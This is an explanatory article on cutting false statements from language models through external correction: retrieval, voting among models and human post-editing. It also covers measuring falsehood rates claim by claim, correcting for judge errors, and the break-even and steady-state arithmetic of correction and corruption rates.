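# Reducing falsehood in language models through external correction: retrieval, voting and human editing

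## What external correction is and why models need it

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on language models, and people use them to answer questions, summarise documents and draft reports. Some of what these chatbots produce is false. External correction is any step that changes a model's output using something outside that model, whether documents, other models or people.

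Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Saudi Arabia and it answers Jeddah instead of Riyadh, an example given in *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025). A search program could find a relevant document, such as an encyclopaedia article on the country, and place it in the model's input beside the question before the model answers. This is called retrieval augmentation. The user could also hold a vote by putting the question to four more models and keeping the most common answer, which would be Riyadh if three of them gave it. Or a human editor or a program could replace Jeddah with Riyadh in the draft. This is called post-editing, which means changing a finished draft instead of writing a new one.

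Questions about capital cities are easy, because nearly every reference work and nearly every model has the right answers. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*) asked three chatbots the harder question of what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and a vote among them would have produced no majority. An editor who didn't know the abbreviation would have had to look it up. Which method can help depends a good deal on why the answer was false.

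### How fluent text comes to be false

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they take a huge body of text and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) as well as possible. The resulting model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that the training text has no true/false labels and gives the model only examples of fluent language. In post-training, developers adjust the model further, often using people's ratings, to make its answers more useful and less often false.

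Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from enough text, but a stranger's birthday does not. Kalai and Vempala (2024) turned this difference into a theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their running example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. "Sandwich" is a good prediction after "tuna", but if a model makes up a whole sentence of this sort, it will almost certainly be false, because the possible lunches that people did not eat vastly outnumber the ones they did.

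The theorem applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability appear about that often, on average, in natural text. Natural text will continue to contain arbitrary facts that were absent from the training data, so a calibrated model must assign some probability to unseen facts. Alan Turing's classical estimate of this probability is the share of observations in the sample that occurred exactly once. The model must spread this probability over plausible statements it has never seen, and because it cannot tell the few true ones from the many false ones, nearly all of the probability goes to falsehoods.

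So the model's rate of false statements of that kind is, with high probability, at least the share of such facts that appeared exactly once in training, minus an allowance for miscalibration and two terms that are usually small. If half of all posts about lunches appear only once in the training data, about half of the lunches that a calibrated model reports will be made up. This holds even if the training data contain no errors.

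Kalai and Vempala make clear that the bound gives no reason to expect falsehoods about facts that the training text repeats, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic. Yet invented references have been among the most notorious errors of language models, even though authors, libraries and indexes list the same book or article many times. These errors must have another cause, perhaps the model's limited capacity to store so many titles.

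Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that receive a question and may reply "I don't know". Their proof uses the model as a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. The rate of errors in generated text is then at least about twice the rate at which this classifier misclassifies an equal mix of valid and false statements. If nothing in the data distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, the classifier must often misclassify them, so the model must often generate false ones. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong just after pretraining.

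Post-training should repair this but only partly does. The same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a finished product, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July (written as 03-07, in the day-month format the question required), 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn.

Their explanation for what survives post-training is the way developers score models. A benchmark is a standard set of questions for comparing models, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, that is, declining to answer instead of risking a false answer. A guessed birthday has one chance in 365 of earning the point; "I don't know" has none. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine score in this way. OpenAI gives an example from SimpleQA,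 a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gives nearly three times as many false answers as the other model. Subtracting three points for each wrong answer would reverse the order, and answering would then raise a model's expected score only when its chance of being right was above 75%. This arithmetic is sound, but it is harder to establish how strongly such rankings influence what developers build. That part of the argument depends on how developers choose among candidate models.

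Human ratings can also encourage models to fabricate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a 2025 survey, describes how raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and therefore counts post-training among the incentives to fabricate.

Models learn other falsehoods from what people write. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely given the text a model learned from. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The paper contrasts the superstition with an arithmetic error, in which GPT-3 gave 14812 for 1241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). Learning the training text better should fix the arithmetic but can make the superstition more likely. The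 paper's model scores are now out of date, and post-training has since reduced common misconceptions. Imitative falsehoods still matter for voting, because models that learned from the same web pages can repeat the same mistake.

Researchers disagree about whether falsehood is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable standard of truth on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample. A system that has a calculator and a database of answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else, never asserts a falsehood. Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether an abstention counts as a failure. It is a failure for a user who needs the answer, though a much less harmful one than a confident error.

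### False, ungrounded and outdated claims

A single answer can mix true and false statements, so the natural unit for measuring falsehood is the claim, a statement that can be judged true or false by itself. The falsehood rate, *f*, is the share of claims that are false, or the share of false answers in studies that count whole answers.

The claim "Charles Dickens wrote *Pride and Prejudice*" is false. A claim is ungrounded if the cited or supplied source does not support it, whether or not it is true. In an example from Alansari and Luqman, a model correctly names Jane Austen as the novel's author but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which the reference text does not mention. The date may well be right, but a reader who has only that text cannot confirm it.

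A claim can be false because it is outdated. "Elizabeth II is the queen of the United Kingdom" was true until September 2022, and a model whose training text ends before then is likely to repeat it. An article from 2019 would also support it, so a claim can be grounded in a source and still be false. Anyone who checks a draft against sources therefore needs to establish both that the source supports the claim and that the source is correct and recent enough.

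The word "hallucination" covers several of these cases, but researchers define it differently. OpenAI uses it for plausible but false statements, while Alansari and Luqman also include unsupported ones. Hallucination rates measured under these two definitions are therefore not directly comparable.

### Retraining, self-correction and external correction

External correction works on one output at a time and leaves the model's parameters alone, whereas retraining changes the parameters and so affects every later answer. If an editor changes Jeddah to Riyadh today, the model may well produce Jeddah again tomorrow. But an editor or a search program can use a fact that became true this morning, without waiting for a new model.

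The literature uses the term "self-correction" in two ways, and one of them overlaps with external correction. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, use it for any procedure in which language models refine a response as they run, even if they use a web search. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, studied only "intrinsic self-correction", in which a model revises its own answer without outside feedback. Under this narrower definition, self-correction adds no new information, and revising an answer with a web search counts as external correction.

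Huang and colleagues found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning and sometimes did worse after trying. More recent results are better, at least for some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions and then revise their answers. On logic puzzles in which a model can test a proposed solution against the stated conditions, revision removed about 66% of the initial errors on average. Results were less clear on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5%, but this looks more like a second round of guessing than correction, because the model changed right answers to wrong ones on 8.5% of the questions and wrong answers to right ones on 11%.

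A logic puzzle contains all the information needed to check its solution, but a question about someone's birthday gives a model nothing to check a date against. Models have some usable signals of their own uncertainty, so rechecking its answer may lead a model to replace a false date with "I don't know", but it cannot supply a date the model never learned.

### What each method brings in

Retrieval gives a model documents that can contain facts that appeared only once in the training text, never appeared in it, or changed after training ended. Kalai and Vempala point out that their analysis justifies consulting a database of facts, even one built solely from the training data, because the database stores facts exactly and a model may fail to reproduce them. The gain depends on finding the right document, and a wrong or outdated one can lead the model to replace a true answer with a false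 one. Any correction step therefore has a correction rate, *c*, the share of wrong outputs that it makes right, and a corruption rate, *γ*, the share of right outputs that it makes wrong. If people repeat the step, the falsehood rate may settle at a steady state, where the step introduces as many errors as it removes.

Voting draws on what other models learned, along with their mistakes, but consults no new documents. It relies on the models being wrong on different questions, or at least in different ways, so that the true answer gets more votes than any single false one. Error correlation, the tendency of several models to be wrong on the same questions, makes voting less effective.

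A human editor can draw on her own knowledge and on sources that a search program may not reach, such as a paid archive, a colleague, or the person whose birthday is in question. She can also notice that a question makes no sense or that a source is out of date. But these checks take time, and she may skip them. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is called automation bias, and fluent prose gives an editor few visible signs of where to start checking.

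## Measuring the falsehood rate before and after correction

To find out whether a correction step works, someone has to count the falsehoods before and after it, which is hard to do reliably. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of training models to be more truthful and found that the choice of evidence source, judge and scoring convention moved the scores more than any of the five methods did. Those methods retrain a model instead of correcting its output, but measuring a correction requires the same choices.

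### Answers or claims

For short questions, it is natural to measure the falsehood rate per answer. Researchers can score longer texts as a whole or claim by claim, with very different results. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) put 3,135 prompts about politics and current events to four chatbots with web search. Claude Opus 4.7 made at least one false claim in 41.1% of its answers, but only 4.30% of its claims were false, because an average answer contained 17 claims. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 8.9% and 0.85%. The choice of measure can also change the ranking. Grok 4.3 had a slightly higher falsehood rate than Claude per answer (42.9%) but a lower one per claim (3.62%). The rate per answer matters to readers who will act on the whole text, but the rate per claim is fairer when drafts differ in length, as they usually do after editing.

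Claim-level scoring took its present form in 2023 with *FACTSCORE*, in which Min, Krishna and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Freelancers split each biography into short statements with one piece of information each, and others checked each one against English Wikipedia. A system's FActScore is the percentage of statements that the source supports, averaged over its biographies; ChatGPT scored 58.3%. Whole sentences would be too coarse a unit, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Checking a biography, which contained 26 to 41 statements on average, cost $4, so Min, Krishna and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which one model splits the text and another judges each statement against retrieved Wikipedia passages.

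SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) searches the web instead. A model splits the text into claims that make sense on their own and drops those irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it runs five Google searches, reading the results of each before writing the next query, and then decides whether the results support the claim. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HALLUHARD* that the search service returns only snippets of each page, so SAFE can reject a true claim whose evidence is in a table or a footnote.

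Researchers still use both methods, with newer models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) ran them on GPT-5.4 alongside VeriScore, a 2024 method that extracts only verifiable claims and leaves out opinions and metaphors. Amatya and colleagues also used VeriScore. Later tools are mostly designed to use fewer searches. FaStFact, one of the methods compared in *ElementCheck* (2026), skips the search when the model is already confident about a claim, and *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims to check them against shared evidence.

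Splitting responses into claims is unreliable. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Wilde and colleagues therefore filtered their claims, keeping only those that stood alone, made a single assertion, were specific enough to check and preserved the meaning of the original. *EAVer* scores the splitter separately against a reference list of claims, penalizing it for missing claims and for inventing extra ones. A before-and-after comparison should at least use the same splitter, with the same settings, for both versions.

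### What counts as false

Wilde and colleagues told their fact-checkers to mark claims as false only when the evidence clearly contradicted them, and to mark ambiguous ones as true. VeriScore has the opposite default and gives a claim the same label as a false one if the search finds no support for it. It measures ungrounded claims, so a true but obscure statement counts against the model.

The share of claims that a source doesn't support can differ greatly from the share that are false, and it depends on the source. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported statements from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine. Wikipedia directly contradicted 43% of them. For another 23%, the relevant pages did not mention the matter, and the rest included opinions, annotators' mistakes and an error in Wikipedia itself. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked their models' biographies against the subject's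 Wikipedia article instead of web results, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points for the methods that wrote at length, and the ranking of the methods changed.

The rule, the evidence source and the reference date all need to be set before anyone sees the results. The date is easy to forget. Wilde and colleagues told their fact-checkers the day each answer was written, so that they could judge it by the information available then. Without that date, a correction step that retrieves later news would seem to have fixed a mistake in a draft that was right when the model wrote it.

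### Counting abstentions separately

FActScore excludes abstentions from the calculation, while the annotation guidelines of *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, count them as correct. A system can improve its score under either convention by answering less.

Amatya and colleagues' results on SimpleQA show how this looks in practice. They started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and trained it further with each method. The counts below, for two of the methods, follow from the rates they report for 1,000 questions:

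| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34 | 154 | 812 | 82% |
| After FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 | 79% |
| After FactGRPO | 52 | 534 | 414 | 91% |

FLAME removed 37 false answers, which some users would welcome, but the model got no more questions right than before and only declined to answer more often. FactGRPO added 18 right answers but also 380 wrong ones. Accuracy alone would again favour the model that guesses more, as it did with o4-mini, so a report should give the number of right, wrong and unanswered questions. A correction step that replaces doubtful answers with "I don't know" will produce the same pattern as FLAME.

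### The four outcomes

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, 200 of them wrongly, and a correction step then revises the answers. Scoring the same questions by the same rule before and after gives four possible outcomes for each:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 770 stayed right | 30 corrupted | 800 |
| **Wrong before** | 60 corrected | 140 stayed wrong | 200 |

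The correction rate *c* is 60 out of the 200 wrong answers, or 30%, and the corruption rate *γ* is 30 out of the 800 right ones, or 3.75%. The falsehood rate *f* falls by 3.0 points, from 20% to 17%, because the correction step corrected more answers than it corrupted.

A different 1,000 questions might have given a different gain. With *n* questions, *b* corrected and *d* corrupted, the standard error of the net gain is √(*b* + *d* − (*b* − *d*)²/*n*)/*n*, or 0.94 points here. The 95% interval is 3.0 ± 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.2 to 4.8 points. If the testers had used 1,000 questions before the step and a different 1,000 after it, the same two falsehood rates would give an interval from about −0.4 to 6.4, and they could not tell whether the step had helped. Scoring the same questions both times removes the chance that the second set was easier.

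Amatya and colleagues used McNemar's test for short answers. It counts only the answers that changed between right and wrong, and tests whether chance could plausibly have split them so unevenly between corrections and new errors. A split of 60 to 30 would be very unlikely by chance. The split was much closer in one of their comparisons, where the reinforcement-learning stage of FactGRPO corrected 38 answers and corrupted 42, so accuracy hardly moved although 80 answers had changed. For long texts they used a paired bootstrap, which redraws the test items at random thousands of times and recalculates the difference each time. It's best to redraw whole texts, since claims in one text tend to go wrong together. For example, a model that confuses two people of the same name will get the birthplace, the school and the employer wrong.

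Published totals often don't show how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong. Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after trying to correct itself. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows that GPT-4 could have corrected any number of the nine wrong answers, from none to all, so *c*, the share corrected, could be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

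Reitich's own experiment shows how much the two rates depend on the setting. He had one small model solve 500 arithmetic problems again, this time with another model's worked solutions. Given Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers and corrupted 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of 327 wrong answers and corrupted 10 of 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. A value of *c* or *γ* measured for one step and one kind of question therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, even if the model is the same.

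When very few answers were wrong before correction, any estimate of *c* is imprecise. Reitich adds 0.5 to the number of corrections and 1 to the number of wrong answers, so zero corrections out of nine wrong answers gives an estimate of 5% instead of 0%.

Abstentions and rewritten texts don't fit neatly into the four combinations of right or wrong before and after correction. An answer that changes from wrong to "I don't know" is no longer false but hasn't been corrected, so it needs its own column. For a rewritten text, the scorer has to match each claim in the draft to its counterpart in the final version, count deleted claims separately, and check any claims that the correction step added.

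### How often judges are wrong

In the example so far, whoever scores the answers is always right. Most studies now use a language model to score the answers and check a sample of its scores against human scores.

Model judges agree well with people on narrow questions. In *DocScope* (2026), GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each matched human judgments of factual consistency about 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77 to 0.79. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is what guessing would give and 1 is perfect. People also agree well with each other on narrow questions. In *DEER* (2025), two evaluators who only had to decide whether a cited source supported a claim reached a kappa of 0.80. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three model judges agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims but with another on 80% to 90%, partly because GPT-5.2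 was stricter than the second annotator about overstated claims.

It is harder to settle whether a claim is true. Amatya and colleagues labelled 300 claims by hand and found that VeriScore agreed with their consensus on 84%, more often than the two annotators had agreed with each other (78%). Where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it overstates the falsehood rate. Wilde and colleagues' judge also rejected too many claims. But when senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that the judge had labelled false and the experts had labelled true, they found the judge's verdict correct or reasonable in 60% of cases.

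That result is as much evidence of the experts' unreliability as of the judge's accuracy. Wilde and colleagues' experts agreed only moderately with each other (0.39 on a scale similar to kappa), mostly because they differed over how strictly to apply the standard. *DeepFact* (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims from long research reports in their own fields, and included some claims with known answers without identifying them. The specialists got 60.8% of these right. Human labels are still the best available reference for most tasks, but difficult claims need a second opinion and an explicit way to resolve disagreements.

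### Adjusting for the judge's errors

If testers know how often a judge errs, they can correct for it. Two numbers are needed. Sensitivity is the share of false claims that the judge marks as false, and specificity is the share of true claims that it marks as true. Then:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with sensitivity 0.85 and specificity 0.95 marks 12% of claims as false. The formula gives a true rate of (0.12 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.80, or 8.75%. At that rate, 87.5 of every 1,000 claims are false. The judge flags about 74 of these and wrongly flags 5% of the 912.5 true ones, about 46, for a total of 120. Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply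 it to model judges. They also show that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. This judge overstates falsehood rates below 25% and understates those above it, so it would make a correction that took *f* from 40% to 10% look smaller than it was.

Sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a human-labelled sample, so the interval has to include the uncertainty in both. In the example, if the 12% came from 1,000 claims and sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, the 95% interval would be about 6% to 11%. If they were estimated from 100 false and 100 true claims, Lee and colleagues' variance formula would widen it to about 3% to 14%. Most of the extra width comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because most of the claims are true, so labelling more true claims would narrow the interval fastest.

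When two versions of a text are compared, the judge may also be more lenient towards one of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which two models answered biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Adjusting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with an interval that excluded zero by a wide margin. The judge was barely better than chance at grading Gemma's answers but considerably better at grading Qwen's.

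A correction step could cause the same problem if it adds citations or a more confident tone that sways the judge. Evaluators can guard against this by having people label a sample of the drafts and a sample of the corrected versions, then estimating the judge's error rates on each. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the formula, for each side of a comparison. This value is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance, and when it is close to 0, no adjustment can make the result reliable.

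Judge errors can distort *c* and *γ* even when they don't change the net gain. Suppose a step rewords all 1,000 answers in the earlier example without changing whether any of them is correct. If the judge above errs independently on the two wordings, it will report about 64 corrections and 64 corruptions. The measured net gain will correctly be zero, but *c* will appear to be 30%. Having a person check the answers whose verdict changed would catch most of these spurious changes, and there are usually few enough answers to make this affordable.

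### How a correction can look better than it is

A corrector and a judge that use the same search engine can both rely on the same mistaken page. The corrector copies the error into the text, the judge marks it as supported, and the falsehood rate appears to fall. Using the same model for both roles is risky for a similar reason. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT check its own biographies without any documents, it accepted 90% of the statements, whereas people found support for 58%. It accepted 65% when given Wikipedia passages. These were 2023 models, and ChatGPT also accepted too many statements from a related model, so the figures don't isolate self-preference. Still, a judge from a different developer, with evidence that the corrector did not search, is a safer choice.

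Easy questions also make a correction look more effective than it is. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with web search already answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly and that about 3% of the benchmark's entries are probably faulty, which leaves almost nothing to correct. Methods that look things up also do better on well-documented subjects. In Min and colleagues' test, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most prominent people to 16% for the most obscure, and PerplexityAI's fell by half over the same range even though it could search. Results for common and rare subjects should therefore be reported separately.

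Testers can also make the task easier by using the answer key to decide which answers to revise. Huang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 for comparison, and the number of correct answers rose from 191 to 195 out of 200. Reitich observes that the procedure left right answers alone, so it could not corrupt any. Nobody has such a key in ordinary use. A test set made up entirely of wrong answers has the same defect. It contains no right answers to corrupt, so testers cannot measure *γ* on it.

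The easiest way to lower a falsehood rate is to delete things. Take a draft with 16 true claims and 4 false ones. An editor who cuts all the false claims and ten of the true ones has brought *f* from 20% down to zero, and thrown away most of what the reader wanted. VeriScore guards against this by combining two quantities, which *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets out as follows:

- precision = supported claims / all claims
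- recall = supported claims / *K*, up to a maximum of 1, where *K* is the number of correct claims expected of a good answer

The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. With *K* = 20, the edit raises precision from 0.8 to 1 but cuts recall from 0.8 to 0.3, and F1 drops from 0.8 to 0.46. Amatya and colleagues found that choosing a different but reasonable *K* could change F1 by more than 0.1 for identical texts.

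FAITH, one of the methods tested, had learned to answer in a word or a single sentence. It had the highest precision of these methods on biographies, but it averaged only 0.4 supported claims per response, compared with the original model's 12. On more general questions, its precision was 0.10 if responses without claims scored zero and 0.78 if they were left out.

Padding an answer with true but irrelevant statements lowers its measured falsehood rate, because they dilute the false ones. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims from the count, precision on the general questions fell by 11 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers. Correction by retrieval is especially prone to this problem. About 15% of the statements in PerplexityAI's biographies in 2023 were irrelevant, often because it had copied search results about something else.

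## Calculating whether a correction helps and where repetition settles

Once testers have measured the correction rate *c* and the corruption rate *γ*, they can calculate what a correction step does to the falsehood rate *f*. After the step, the false answers are the ones that were already false and that it failed to fix, a share *f*(1 − *c*) of all answers, plus the true ones that it spoiled, a share (1 − *f*)*γ*. So:

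new *f* = *f*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *f*)*γ*

For the 1,000 questions in the previous section, *f* was 20%, *c* was 30% and *γ* was 3.75%, so the formula gives 14% + 3% = 17%. This necessarily matches the count, because *c* and *γ* were calculated from the same data. Applying these rates to new answers, or to a second pass over the old ones, gives a prediction that can be wrong.

### The break-even point

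A step lowers the falsehood rate if it fixes more answers than it spoils, that is, if *fc* is greater than (1 − *f*)*γ*. The two are equal when the falsehood rate is

*f*\* = *γ* / (*c* + *γ*)

so the step helps only a system whose falsehood rate is above *f*\*. Suppose an editor corrects 40% of the wrong answers she sees and spoils 5% of the right ones. Her break-even point is 0.05/0.45, or 11.1%. She improves a system that is wrong 20% of the time, bringing it down to 16.0%. But if she edits the answers of a system that is wrong only 5% of the time, the rate rises to 7.75%, because in every 1,000 answers she fixes 20 of the 50 wrong ones and spoils about 48 of the 950 right ones.

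Reitich puts the same condition in terms of how many times larger than *γ* the correction rate has to be. The multiplier is the number of right answers for every wrong one, and it climbs steeply as systems improve:

| Falsehood rate before the step | *c* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | *γ* |
| 25% | 3 × *γ* |
| 10% | 9 × *γ* |
| 5% | 19 × *γ* |
| 1% | 99 × *γ* |

If 5% of a model's answers are false, a correction step that spoils more than one in 19 of the right answers does net harm, even if it fixes every wrong one. Many current systems have falsehood rates in this range, at least when testers count claims. In Wilde and colleagues' test of news questions, 4.30% of Claude Opus 4.7's claims were false, as were 0.85% of GPT-5.5's. An editor who fixes 60% of the false claims would do net harm if she also spoiled more than 2.7% of Claude's true claims, or more than 0.5% of GPT-5.5's.

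Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, provides a good illustration from self-correction. He had 29 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) revise their own answers on up to three benchmarks: yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and causal inference (Corr2Cause). Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark. The counts for two of the combinations show why the falsehood rate before the step matters so much. The percentages and break-even points follow from Zhang's counts:

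| | Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | Llama 3.1 70B, yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before | 1,089 of 1,319 (82.6%) | 349 of 3,270 (10.7%) |
| Corrected | 381 (*c* = 35.0%) | 122 (*c* = 35.0%) |
| Corrupted | 44 of 230 (*γ* = 19.1%) | 159 of 2,921 (*γ* = 5.4%) |
| Break-even point *f*\* | 35.3% | 13.5% |
| Wrong after | 57.0% | 11.8% |

Both models corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller one was more than three times as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, but it still corrected far more answers than it spoiled because it started with so few right ones. Its starting score is suspiciously low for school arithmetic. Zhang counts an answer as wrong if the scoring program cannot parse it, so some of the 381 corrections may have fixed only the format of an answer.

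The break-even point also explains the results of Reitich's role-reversal experiment, in which Mistral's worked solutions made Llama 3.2 less accurate at arithmetic, while Llama's made Mistral far more accurate. Working alone, Llama was wrong on 16.2% of the problems, which is below the 40.8% error rate above which Mistral's solutions would have helped. Mistral alone was wrong on 65.4%, far above the break-even point of 6.7% for using Llama's solutions.

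A study's published totals are sometimes enough to calculate a minimum for *f*\*. In Huang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. Reitich calculates that the model must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers. In the most favourable case, it fixed all nine wrong answers and spoiled 17 right ones, which gives an *f*\* of 8.2%. GPT-4's initial error rate was only 4.5%, so self-correction with that prompt was a bad idea for it whatever the unpublished counts were.

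Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), independently derived the same break-even condition for models that revise their own answers, and tested it on arithmetic, harder mathematics and questions that need several steps of reasoning. The models that avoided losing accuracy were those that changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, while o4-mini stayed level and GPT-5 lost accuracy. The 0.5% limit probably reflects how accurate these models already were. The formula does not set a fixed limit, and a model that is wrong half the time could spoil a much larger share of its right answers without losing accuracy overall.

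Liu and Meng also lowered the corruption rate, *γ*, from 2% to zero by prompting GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer first. This turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. The loss presumably built up over several passes, since a corruption rate of 2% can cause a loss of at most two points in one pass. The gain was tiny because the prompt stopped the damage without helping the model fix more errors, so a large improvement still requires raising *c*.

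### Using the break-even point to decide

An estimate of *f*\* is uncertain because both rates are estimates. In the previous section's example, where the step corrected 60 answers and corrupted 30, *f*\* is 11.1%, the same as the editor's, because it depends only on the ratio of *γ* to *c*. The standard error of the logarithm of that ratio is approximately √((1 − *γ*)/*d* + (1 − *c*)/*b*), where *b* is the number of corrections and *d* the number of corruptions. Here it is 0.21, which gives a 95% interval for *f*\* of about 8% to 16%. The step is therefore a safe choice for a system that is wrong 25% of the time and a bad choice for one that is wrong 3% of the time, but the test was too small to show whether it would help at 10% or 14%.

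The formula treats a new error as equally bad as an old one. Zhang suggests adding a factor λ for how much worse it is to spoil a right answer than to leave a wrong one alone, which makes the break-even point λ*γ*/(*c* + λ*γ*). If errors introduced by the editor do twice the damage because readers trust edited text more, the editor's break-even point rises from 11.1% to 20%. Zhang's experiments cover only equal weights.

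A correction step can be more useful when it is run only on the answers it is likely to improve. Reitich tried this with 1,319 arithmetic problems, for which one model wrote two candidate answers and another chose between them. The choice improved accuracy on problems of up to five sentences. On longer problems, it corrected about 4% of the wrong answers and corrupted 7.5% of the right ones. These problems had the highest falsehood rate of any group, 46%, but their break-even point was about 65%. Deciding which answers to correct therefore depends on how often the corrector can fix them as well as how often they are wrong. Reitich picked sentence count after trying six features on the same problems, so the pattern needs confirming on new ones.

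Zhang trained small classifiers to decide, from a model's confidence and the format of its first answer, whether a revision was worth making. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% when the classifier chose which answers to revise. On causal inference with Qwen3-Coder-30B, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while selective revision left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because he could not confirm for every setting that the classifier was chosen without using its test data. They still show that selective revision needs to be compared with both revising nothing and revising everything.

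### Repeating the step

If *c* and *γ* stay the same from one pass to the next, repeated correction brings the falsehood rate to *f*\*, the steady state. This is the same number as the break-even point, since at that rate each pass fixes as many answers as it spoils. Subtracting *f*\* from both sides of the one-step rule gives

new *f* − *f*\* = (1 − *c* − *γ*)(*f* − *f*\*)

so every pass multiplies the remaining distance to the steady state by 1 − *c* − *γ*. After *t* passes from a starting rate *f*₀, the falsehood rate is *f*\* + (1 − *c* − *γ*)ᵗ(*f*₀ − *f*\*). For the editor with rates of 40% and 5%, the multiplier is 0.55:

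| Passes | Starting at 20% | Starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 16.0% | 7.75% |
| 2 | 13.8% | 9.3% |
| 3 | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| 5 | 11.6% | 10.8% |

The two texts end up equally inaccurate, and only a better ratio of *c* to *γ* can bring either error rate below 11.1%, however many passes are made. An editor who corrected 4% of wrong answers and spoiled 0.5% of right ones would have the same steady state but would need about 15 passes to get halfway to it.

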